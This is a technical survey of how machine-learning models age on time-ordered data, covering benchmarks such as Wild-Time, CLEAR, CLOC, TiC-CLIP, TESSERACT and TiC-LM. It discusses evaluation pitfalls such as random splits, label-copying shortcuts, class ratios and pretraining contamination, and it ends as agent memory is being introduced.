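| Task | Ordinary training, same period | Ordinary training, later data | Continual update, later data | Best of 13 methods, later data |
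|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a portrait, 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| Land use from a satellite image, 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days, 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital, 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 78.0 |
| News category from a headline, 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Subject of a preprint from its title, 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

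Models trained in the ordinary way did worse on later data in every task. The abstract gives the average drop as 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the same-period score. Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which performance fell substantially, so neither figure is an estimate of how fast models degrade in general.

No specialised method was consistently better than ordinary training. On five tasks some method beat it, but none of the 13 came first on more than two tasks, and a team would have had to know in advance which one to use. Some of the leads may also be noise, because over three runs the standard deviation for ordinary training was 6.2 points on the portraits and 9.0 on hospital deaths, more than the winner's lead on either task. The lead on preprint titles is more convincing, at 4.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.0. Continual updates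 did well there, probably because training in date order biases a model towards the most recent years. On satellite images and hospital deaths, they scored almost ten points worse than pooling the data.

Splitting the data at a single date tests only one version of the model. Yao and colleagues therefore added a streaming evaluation, which updates the model in each period, scores it on the next *K* periods, and reports both the average and the worst result. With *K* = 2, the invented fraud detector's first two versions average 81.5%, and their worst results average 78.5%. The detector's next-period score is 85%. A team that replaces its model every period should set *K* to 1, since a larger value also scores each version on periods after it has been replaced. Most of Yao and colleagues' streaming results agreed with those from their fixed split.

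### Why test-then-train and a random split disagree

Lin and colleagues designed CLEAR, the photograph benchmark, for the test-then-train protocol. They sorted 7.8 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr by upload date and divided them into 11 periods with equal numbers of pictures. Ten of the periods have 300 labelled images for each of 11 classes, including computers, cameras and cosplay. The data changes gradually, and in one experiment a model trained on the first labelled period had 90% accuracy on that period and 82% on the last.

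Switching from a random split to test-then-train has two opposing effects on the score. Testing on newer data lowers it, while training on the 30% of each period that the random split set aside for testing raises it. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Method | Same period, 70% of data for training | Next period, 70% for training | Next period, all data for training |
|---|---|---|---|
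| Replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| Replay on pretrained features | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

The difference between the first two columns measures ageing, because both use the same amount of training data. Comparing only the random-split and test-then-train scores would suggest that the models do not age, because in the first three rows the test-then-train score is higher than the random-split score it is supposed to correct. The last column best estimates the performance users would get, since a real team would also train its released version on all its labelled data.

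GDumb beat specialised methods on several Split streams, but here it is 11 points behind plain replay. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the gradual change in the photographs, which makes it worthwhile to continue training the previous network.

### Winning a stream by copying labels

CLEAR updates a model at most ten times. *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021) introduced a much longer stream called CLOC, with 39 million Flickr photographs spanning nine years. The model has to predict in which of 712 regions of the world each photograph was taken. It makes predictions for a small batch, receives the correct answers and trains on them with a fixed amount of computation before the next batch arrives.

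Cai and colleagues checked that the data in their stream shift over time by training one model on photographs from 2010 and another on the same number of photographs drawn from all years. The 2010 model's accuracy dropped sharply on photographs from other years, while the other model's accuracy did not peak on those from 2010.

People often upload several pictures of the same place in a row, so the last few locations can be used to predict the next one. Cai and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping consecutive pictures from one user into an album and scoring only the first album in each batch. They also tested a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common region among the last ten. It did far better than chance, but not as well as their trained model.

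In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured how serious the flaw is when every incoming image counts toward the score. On CLOC, a classifier that never looks at the images scored 17%. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, repeating the previous image's label scored 50%, compared with 0.01% for random guessing.

Neural networks can learn the same trick. Hammoud and colleagues updated one network on only the latest images and another on a random sample of all past images. The table shows each network's accuracy, in percent, on the next images in the stream and on images held back from the whole stream.

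| Images used for updates | Landmarks, next | Landmarks, whole stream | CLOC, next | CLOC, whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random sample of the past | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

The first network, trained on the latest landmarks, is more accurate on the next images but has forgotten nearly everything else. Hammoud and colleagues propose "near-future accuracy", which skips some images between the last training image and the test image. They use the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, because a longer gap would add real distribution shift. The gap was 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC. With the 256-image gap, the first network's accuracy fell by about 70 points. The other network's accuracy hardly changed and was now the higher of the two.

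This also casts doubt on Cai and colleagues' conclusion that learning new data and retaining old data conflict. They had concluded this partly because the training schedule that worked worst on incoming images worked best on old ones. When measured by near-future accuracy, methods designed for retention also adapted best, so copying may have caused some of the apparent conflict.

The flaw matters much less for models that a team retrains on a schedule. CLOC averages about 12,000 photographs a day, so a gap of 16,384 photographs is less than a day and a half. A model that stays fixed for a month could gain from copying recent labels only at the very start of the month. Late labels have the same effect as the gap, since a fraud detector whose newest labels are two weeks old has no recent answers to copy. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) studies such delays on CLOC, the landmarks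 dataset and two of the *Wild-Time* datasets.

A system that updates every few minutes and actually receives labels at once can legitimately use recent labels as evidence. Its designers should still report the blind classifier's score, so that readers can see how much of the model's performance comes from the input.

Practice has changed only partly. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists near-future accuracy among its measures. But *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), which almost doubled the best average accuracy on CLOC, still scores the model on the next images without a gap. It also counts all images, whereas Cai and colleagues count only the first album. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) warns that results under the two rules are not directly comparable. The last two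 studies could not obtain about 5% of the photographs, so their data also differ slightly from the original.

A replay can also account for training time. *Real Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) keeps the stream running while a method trains, so a method that takes twice as long trains on only half of the data. An older version of the model makes the predictions during training.

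### Yearly updates of an image-text model

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from captioned images to judge how well a text fits a picture, so it can classify or search for images without further training. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for updating such models once a year. Its largest data stream has 12.7 billion image-text pairs from web pages, dated 2014 to 2022 and grouped into seven time steps. Two smaller streams, from Flickr and the discussion site Reddit, have four steps each.

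Garg and colleagues allow a continual update the same amount of computation, *C*, at every step. Retraining from scratch gets *C* at the first step, 2*C* at the second and so on, because there are more data each time. Over *T* steps, the continual updates use *TC* and retraining from scratch uses *T*(*T* + 1)*C*/2, which is (*T* + 1)/2 times as much. This ratio is 4 for seven steps and 2.5 for four, matching the savings they report. The savings therefore follow from the benchmark's rules, and the open question was how much worse the continually updated models would perform.

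The next table shows results for the large version of the web stream, the middle of three sizes. The ImageNet column gives the final model's accuracy on that standard photograph collection. The other scores measure how often the model's first choice is correct when it matches images with captions from particular years.

| Training method | Relative computation | ImageNet | Backward | Same-period | Forward |
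|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual update, new data only | 1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Continual update, replaying all old data | 1 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| Same, with more computation | 1.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Retraining from scratch | 4 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

With 1.5 times the basic computation budget, replay came within 0.6 points of retraining from scratch on ImageNet while using 2.7 times less computation. Garg and colleagues say that replay on the basic budget stays within 1% of retraining from scratch on the dated tests, but its backward score here is 2.2 points lower.

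Replay helped with old data but hardly at all with future data, where all four scores are within a point of each other. A service that handles only new images would have little reason to store and replay old ones at this scale. On the smaller streams, replay did help with future data, raising the forward score from 23.7 to 27.6 on Flickr and from 27.5 to 33.4 on Reddit.

The saving also depends on keeping the old weights. When Garg and colleagues trained a Flickr model from scratch at each step with only the basic budget, its same-period score was 41.4, compared with 60.2 for a model updated continually on the same data.

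Tests on time-stamped data can also reveal ageing that standard tests miss. OpenAI's original CLIP models were trained on data up to 2020. On captions and images from 2021 and 2022, they scored about 8% lower than newer models from the OpenCLIP project, although they appeared slightly more robust on variants of ImageNet. The gap was especially wide for captions that mention COVID-19. In a classification test with time-stamped images, the gap averaged about 1% but was about 4% for motor vehicles. Ageing is concentrated in subjects that have changed, so an average over many classes can hide it.

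### Random splits and class ratios in malware detection

Malware detection resembles fraud detection because criminals keep rewriting their programs. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 to find out why published detectors looked almost perfect. They tested two detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, first with a random split and then by training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the following two years. They also varied the proportion of malware, which they estimate is about 10% in real use. The scores are F1, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms.

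| Split | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| By date | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| By date | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split inflates scores because variants of the same malicious program end up in both the training and test data. A deployed detector also encounters malware families that did not exist when it was trained.

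A high proportion of malware inflates F1 scores because the detector has fewer benign apps to flag wrongly. Suppose a detector catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. Among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it raises 60 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for an F1 of 0.59. If 900 are malicious, the same detector raises 540 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 rises to 0.75. At that ratio, a program that called every app malware would score 0.95, so the dated scores of 0.94 and 0.96 in the table are not evidence that a detector can distinguish malware from benign apps.

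Pendlebury and colleagues recommend three rules:

- All training data must be older than all test data.
- The malware and the honest apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can tell them apart by which version of Android they were written for.
- The test data must contain a realistic proportion of malware.

They summarise performance over time with a measure called AUT, for "area under time". If *f*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>) is the score in test period *k* and there are *N* periods, then

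AUT(*f*, *N*) = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ<sub>*k*=1…*N*−1</sub> [*f*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>) + *f*(*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>)]/2

AUT is an average that gives the first and last periods half as much weight as the others. In the invented fraud detector example, M1 scores 84, 78 and 72 in the three periods after its training, so its AUT is (81 + 75)/2 = 78. A detector that scored 78 in every period would have the same AUT, so readers need the separate scores as well.

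Over 24 months, AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network. MaMaDroid had ranked first in the published scores. But the neural network's lead is for models that go two years without an update. DREBIN was better for the first few months, so a team that retrains monthly might prefer it. The number of periods in AUT, like *K* in *Wild-Time*, should match how long a version stays in service.

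Recent work on malware still uses this approach. *DRMD* (2025) repeats the three rules, and *SEED* (2026) reports AUT. The extended version of the original work, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes testing whether a detector's confidence also stays reliable, which matters when a team uses that confidence to choose which cases people check.

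Estimates of how much malware detectors degrade over time vary widely. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They trained LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, on the first two years. Its F1 was 97% on apps from those years that were held back from training, 59% on apps from 2016–2017 and 47% on apps from 2018–2025. In *AsmRAG* (2026), three malware detectors lost only 1.7 to 4.3 points between mid-2023 and the second half of 2024.

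In *LAMDA*, F1 fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered in 2019–2022 and fell again from 2023 to 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute this uneven decline to varying amounts of drift, but the class ratio may also have contributed. They aimed for equal numbers of malicious and honest apps, which breaks the third rule, and could not find enough malware for 2017 and for 2023 onwards. A smaller share of malware lowers F1 even if the detector is just as good. The overall ageing is real, however, because the share of malware that LightGBM missed, which does not depend on the class ratio, rose from 2% to 51% and then 64%.

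### Models that have already seen the future

Replaying an archive is a fair test only if the model knows nothing about later periods. This is hard to guarantee for pretrained models, because developers train them on the same kind of public data that researchers use to build benchmarks. CLEAR and CLOC come from YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos. OpenAI selected 15 million images from this collection in its work on CLIP, and *TiC-CLIP* uses the same selection as its Flickr stream.

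If a researcher builds a model that is supposed to date from 2007 on top of CLIP, whose training data run to 2020, the model may already recognise the phones and cameras of 2014. That would make its forward scores too high and updates look less necessary than they were. Removing the benchmark's own images from the pretraining data would not solve this, since other pictures and texts from 2014 contain the same knowledge. The headline and preprint tasks in *Wild-Time* carry a similar risk because they start from DistilBERT, a language model released in 2019, while the headline training data end in 2015.

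Contamination can also distort comparisons between finished models. Some of the newer models that beat OpenAI's on recent captions had trained on DataComp, the collection that Garg and colleagues drew the test pairs from, so part of these models' lead may come from having seen those pairs.

A later model can also affect which records enter the benchmark. To build CLEAR, Lin and colleagues used CLIP, a model from 2021, to find candidate images for each class, then paid people to remove the wrong ones, about 20% of the total. The workers could not restore images that CLIP had missed, so CLEAR probably has too few images that CLIP finds hard to recognise.

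One way to avoid leakage is to pretrain only on data from before the stream begins. Lin and colleagues did this with 700,000 unlabelled photographs from the earliest period. Replay on the resulting features reached 91.4% on the next period, compared with 78.1% for a smaller network without pretraining. TiC-LM applies a similar design to language models, with monthly updates on dated web pages.

Another solution is to test only on records from after the model's training data end. *AsmRAG* does this with its store of known programs, which ends before the test period, but its language model would need an equally early cutoff. Such a test also soon becomes outdated, because the next generation of models will have trained on its data. Designers could measure the effect of this exposure by running the same stream with two similar starting models, one pretrained on data from before the stream and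 one on later data.

### What archives leave out

An archive usually contains each record's final label but not the date that label became known. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. They trained their detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them first on apps from January 2015. Some of the 2014 verdicts had not yet settled by then, so a real team training at that time would have had worse labels. Benchmark designers can correct for this if they know when each label arrived, as in the Coinbase replay.

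A model's effect on its own future data is harder to reproduce in a replay. Haque and colleagues note that malware authors change their code to evade detection. Archived programs were written to evade the detectors of their time, so a new kind of detector faces no attacks designed against it and will probably perform better than it would in use. In fraud detection, nobody can score a new model on payments that the old one blocked, because their outcomes are unknown. Measuring these feedback effects requires observing deployed systems.

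These benchmarks also lack new tasks, often because researchers remove them. Yao and colleagues kept only the news categories that appear in every year, and CLOC takes its regions from the first 5% of the photographs. A payment archive prepared this way would leave out card testing, because that category did not exist when the records began.

Keeping every category would help only with tasks that somebody recorded at the time. If investigators first recognised card testing in March, the payments from January and February have no label for it. Engineers can label those payments later, but they should give the model those labels only from March onwards, because no earlier version of the model could have trained on them.

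## Simulating years of language model updates on web data

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. It has no information about events after its newest training text. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers have good reason to update an old one instead. TiC-CLIP compared these two options for image-text models over seven time steps. TiC-LM, by Li and colleagues, compared them for language models over 113 successive updates.

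### The rules of the simulation

TiC-LM takes its text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It uses 114 of the archive's snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024, and gives them to the model one at a time. It treats each snapshot as a month, although some months have no snapshot.

No step in preparing a month's data may use anything from later months. The recipe that Li and colleagues started from breaks this rule twice. It removes duplicate pages across the whole archive, and it filters pages with a quality classifier trained on examples from all years, including text written by GPT-4. Li and colleagues therefore remove duplicates only within each month and leave out the classifier. They also train their models from random weights, so no earlier pretraining can leak knowledge of later years.

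A continual run trains on 220 billion or 440 billion tokens in total. The first 110 billion come from May 2013, because a real developer would have plenty of data for a first model and would want that model to be useful immediately. Each of the other 113 months supplies an equal share of the rest, which is about 2.9 billion tokens per update in the larger run.

Li and colleagues used only the first ten months to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. This prevents temporal leakage, but ten months were too short to reveal the main problem, forgetting. Two learning rates and a schedule that lowers the rate over the years all had a backward score of 0.002 on those months (lower is better), which indicates almost no forgetting. Over the whole period, they scored 0.072, 0.062 and 0.058. A benchmark with only ten updates would have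 shown almost none of the forgetting and little of the difference between the settings.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained seven models from scratch, one for May 2013, one for every other January from 2015 to 2023, and one for July 2024. Each model sampled equally from all months up to its date and trained on as many tokens as the smaller continual run had used by then. Training all seven took 1.16 trillion tokens. On any date, the newest of these models represents the one a team that retrains every two years would be using.

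### Regret

TiC-LM reports regret, which corrects for the fact that some months of web text are harder to predict than others. If *E*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> is the error on month *j* of a model trained up to month *i*, and *E*\*<sub>*j*</sub> is the error on that month of the model retrained in July 2024, then

*R*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> = *E*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> − *E*\*<sub>*j*</sub>

The error is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A regret of 0.08 means the model's perplexity is about 8% higher than the reference model's.

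Suppose a model has an error of 2.30 on a month in 2016 and 2.50 on a month in 2020, and the reference model's errors are 2.22 and 2.47. The model's regrets are then 0.08 and 0.03, so it is weaker on the older text relative to the reference model, even though its error is higher on the newer text.

Under Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula, a model can score better because it learned a month badly at first. Using a fixed reference prevents this. Regret can be negative because a model can outperform the reference.

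### Schedules and replay

The learning-rate schedule was one of the two choices that mattered most in the continual runs. The basic schedule starts every month at the same rate and lowers it during the month. The best starting rate was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the rate used in the initial training. The decaying schedule also lowers the starting rate from month to month, so later updates change the model less.

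The other choice is how much of each update's token budget goes to replay. With half replay, 50% of the tokens come from the new month and the rest are split equally among the earlier months. By the last update in the larger run, each earlier month gets about 13 million tokens. With equal shares, each update draws the same number of tokens from every month so far, so the newest month's share eventually falls below 1%.

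The table gives the average regret of models with 3 billion parameters, or weights, on held-out pages from the same web snapshots.

| Method | Tokens | Backward | Same-period | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, decaying schedule | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, decaying schedule | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
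| Equal shares, decaying schedule | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Half replay, decaying schedule | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |
| Retrained series | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Continual updates with half replay, the decaying schedule and 440 billion tokens matched the retrained series on old text and beat it on current and future text, using 62% fewer tokens. Replay was essential to this result. EWC lowered backward regret only to 0.055, and Learning without Forgetting did not lower it at all, although both took about 30% more computing time.

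The continual model's advantage comes partly from longer training. By July 2024 it has seen twice as many tokens as the model retrained on that date. When both have seen 220 billion tokens, the retrained series is better on all three averages. Reusing old weights therefore frees computation that a team can spend on further training, but it doesn't produce a better model from the same amount of training.

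The saving from continual training also depends on how often a team would otherwise retrain from scratch. A team that needed a new model only in July 2024 could train one from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the larger continual run used. Retraining from scratch at all 114 snapshots would take about 18.8 trillion tokens, roughly 43 times as many as that run.

The retrained series' same-period regret is also higher because its models are sometimes out of date when tested. Li and colleagues tested at 12 dates, roughly one a year, and at six of them the newest retrained model was about a year old. Retraining every January would lower the regret but cost more. None of the three averages is a next-period score. The forward average includes text from up to a decade after a model's training data, long after a monthly update would have replaced the model.

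Training on new data alone is the best method in the table if only current and future text matters. If old text matters too, replaying a small amount of old data helps a lot. The next table shows the effect of different mixtures of old and new data at 220 billion tokens with the basic schedule.

| New data in each update | Backward | Same-period | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |
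| 90% | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.162 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.164 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.066 | 0.175 |

Replaying 10% old data removes almost half of the backward regret and adds only 0.002 to same-period regret. Raising replay from 50% to 90% hardly helps with old text and makes the model much worse on new text. TiC-CLIP recommended giving every time step an equal share of the data. This works better over seven steps than over 114 because the newest step keeps a much larger share.

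### Why one score misleads

Li and colleagues also tested the models on dated text about particular subjects, including accepted answers from question-and-answer websites, documentation for successive releases of two programming libraries, and Wikipedia passages that had or had not changed since the previous version. The table gives same-period regret at 440 billion tokens for the continual methods.

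| Test | New data only | Half replay | Half replay, decaying schedule | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| English-usage answers | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
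| Wikipedia, changed | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.030 |

Replay improves performance on mathematics, which changes slowly, and on NumPy, a numerical library from 1995 that appears most in the older snapshots. It hurts performance on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask about current tools, and on PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016. Half of the data in each replay update comes from old pages, many of which predate PyTorch.

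The three continual methods have similar average regrets over the seven tests, between 0.033 and 0.037, but their regrets on PyTorch range from −0.002 to 0.070. The method that matched or beat the retrained series on general web text does worse than it on five of the seven tests. The retrained series also scores slightly higher on 22 standard tests of general ability, averaging 50.6 against 49.3.

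The Wikipedia results suggest that a model can forget old web pages without forgetting the facts in them. A model's performance on a given month of Wikipedia often peaked years after it trained on that month's snapshot, even without replay. Facts keep reappearing on later pages, while other features of old pages, such as formatting, may not. Backward regret on general web text therefore overstates how much a model has forgotten for a user who only wants the facts.

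### What TiC-LM leaves out

All of TiC-LM's dated tests measure perplexity. Li and colleagues also built factual questions from Wikipedia, but their models answered so few correctly that the results were too noisy to compare methods. Perplexity can detect small differences between weak models, but a developer cannot tell from it how many more of users' questions a model would get wrong.

The models are small and have had no instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All versions use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, even though vocabulary changes over the 11 years. The training text comes only from the web, whereas developers usually add curated sources. New subjects such as PyTorch appear in the data, but the model's task is always to predict text.

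According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), replaying a small amount of old data and raising the learning rate again let models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learn from new collections of text with almost no loss on the old. The advice from that work, which predates TiC-LM, was to raise the rate to about its original level. This would have been harmful in TiC-LM, probably because its updates are much smaller and more frequent. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) estimates the best learning rate from the amount of computation already used and the amount planned. For an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and updated on 55 billion, the estimate was between 0.00003 and 0.0001, close to TiC-LM's best rate.

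TiC-LM fixes the size of each update, so replaying old data leaves less room for new data. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats replay as extra training, so compared with no replay, 25% replay increases computation by a third and 50% doubles it. For its larger models, using extra computation to add parameters worked better than raising replay above 25%.

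Li and colleagues suggest adapting the amount of replay as training proceeds. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adapts it to changes of subject rather than changes over time. It records which old and new examples a small model selects during training, then trains a larger model on the same examples in the same order. None of these larger experiments has both a long series of dated updates like TiC-LM's and a series of retrained models for comparison.

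### Updating models that are already trained

Most teams start from a finished model rather than from random weights. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. The main update used 6 billion tokens of educational text from up to mid-2025, with no deliberate replay of earlier training data. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of questions generated from news articles, and measured macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the possible answers.

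Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, with an average gain of 0.043 across all six. Five also improved on questions about earlier events, by an average of 0.027. Each model's average score on 13 tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its original score, although the two OLMo2 models lost six to seven points on one test of common sense. Öncel and colleagues conclude that updating on web data does not cause catastrophic forgetting. They attribute this to hidden replay, since 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new snapshots had appeared in an earlier one.

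Hidden replay can't be the whole explanation. TiC-LM also kept pages that reappeared in later months, yet its models forgot old web text badly without deliberate replay. The studies differ in what they measure, and TiC-LM's Wikipedia results also suggest that models retain facts better than old pages when they are updated. The studies also differ in the number of updates, since most of Öncel and colleagues' results were measured after only one.

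Many individual answers changed even though the averages stayed stable. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, the updated Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from wrong to right on 13.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10.4%. A change from right to wrong is called a negative flip. Across 191 comparisons, each additional correct answer came with about 0.6 negative flips. Some of these flips are probably changed guesses, since the original model answered only 61% of the questions correctly, and guessing would get 50%.

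It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from learning about new events. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions about pages published after their last training snapshot. The models improved by 0.028 on average on these questions, even though the updates could not have taught them about those events. The gain for events covered by the training period was only 0.015 larger, about as much as results changed when the researchers repeated a run.

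An experiment that updated the 3-billion-parameter Llama model three times in succession supports the same conclusion. Each update used six months of text, and together they covered early 2024 to mid-2025.

| Questions about | Original | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | One update on all the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| First half of 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
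| Second half of 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| First half of 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

The first update contained only text from the first half of 2024. It raised the score on questions about that period by 0.024, but on questions about the first half of 2025 by 0.059. More training on educational text may have made the model better at this kind of question in general. A control update on the same amount of older text would measure this effect, but the study didn't include one.

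Forgetting did not build up over three small updates, and the resulting model was about as good as one given a single large update. This is encouraging for teams that update rarely, but TiC-LM's models also showed almost no forgetting in their first ten months. The study has no models retrained from scratch, so it cannot show what a team loses by updating instead of retraining. It also reports the best of up to nine learning rates for each model, which may overstate the gains a team could expect on new questions.

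Öncel and colleagues tested instruction tuning, which TiC-LM lacks. After identical tuning, the updated 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% for the version that was not updated. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one, depending on the update's settings.

### Fresh questions from the news

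*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that produces new questions every day. A language model uses six articles to write true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that nobody could have answered with certainty before publication, such as one about the starting price of a new phone. Each question tests forecasting in models whose training data end before the article appeared, and memory in later models.

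Dai and colleagues used 31,510 questions about news from 2020 to 2024 to test models of that time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end on true-or-false questions, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% per year before its knowledge cutoff and 19% per year after it. But across the five models with known cutoffs and both question types, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in only six of ten comparisons.

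Some of the decline may have causes other than ageing. Most models became less accurate over time even when they could read the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues blame outdated internal representations, but later questions may just be harder. Dai and colleagues also changed the models that write the questions in late 2024. Daily Oracle has no reference model like TiC-LM's to separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of an older model.

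Whether a model's accuracy declines after its training cutoff can also depend on how the questions are written. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 reasoning questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on papers from after their cutoffs. When the questions asked models to fill in words missing from abstracts, accuracy after the cutoff fell in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. Having seen a text makes its missing words easier to fill in, so a fill-in test will make updates look more valuable than a reasoning test will.

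*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, includes older models to correct for question difficulty. It has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Four older models stayed near 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, so a fall in a newer model's accuracy is unlikely to come from harder questions. The aim is to find the month in which the newer model's accuracy reaches its later, lower level.

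The month when a model's accuracy reaches the lower level does not always match the developer's stated cutoff. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy did not reach that level until June. Resampling the questions gave dates from March to June. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, both dates were June 2026, but accuracy had been declining since October 2025. A benchmark that uses the stated cutoff to sort questions into "before" and "after" will therefore put some in the wrong group. Designers can check the cutoff with such tests or with *LLMLagBench* (2025), which looks for sudden drops in accuracy across 1,713 questions about news events.

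Missing knowledge harms some tasks more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recalled companies' quarterly earnings 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after. An older model's accuracy fell by only nine points on the same questions. The models were also given financial reports and asked to forecast the next quarter's earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol's average error more than doubled between the two periods, but the older model's error grew by about as much. The later period was harder to forecast for both models, so the larger error is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's missing knowledge hurt its forecasts.

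Many deployed models can also search the web, which reduces the need for updates. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which asks about very recent news, turning off internet access lowered accuracy by 17 to 74.5 points, to between 3.5% and 21.5%. But in Dai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with outdated articles than with none. A benchmark for a model that searches should therefore test each version with and without search, and limit the search to pages available on the simulated date.

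## Tests of whether AI agents improve over a sequence of tasks

The systems in the earlier sections learn by changing their weights. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a database or a command line, can also improve while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the marketplace uses an agent to investigate disputed payments. On Monday the agent finds out that one payment processor records refunds as negative sales, and writes this in a file. On Tuesday it reads the file instead of working this out again.

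### Which parts may change

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both kinds of learning with one formula:

(*θ*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, *s*<sub>*n*+1</sub>) = *U*<sub>*n*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*n*</sub>, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here *θ* is the weights, *s* is whatever the system keeps outside them, *e* is new experience and *U* is the learning procedure. A continual update changes *θ*, while an agent with frozen weights changes only *s*. The agent's harness is the software that stores *s*, passes parts of it to the model and carries out the model's actions.

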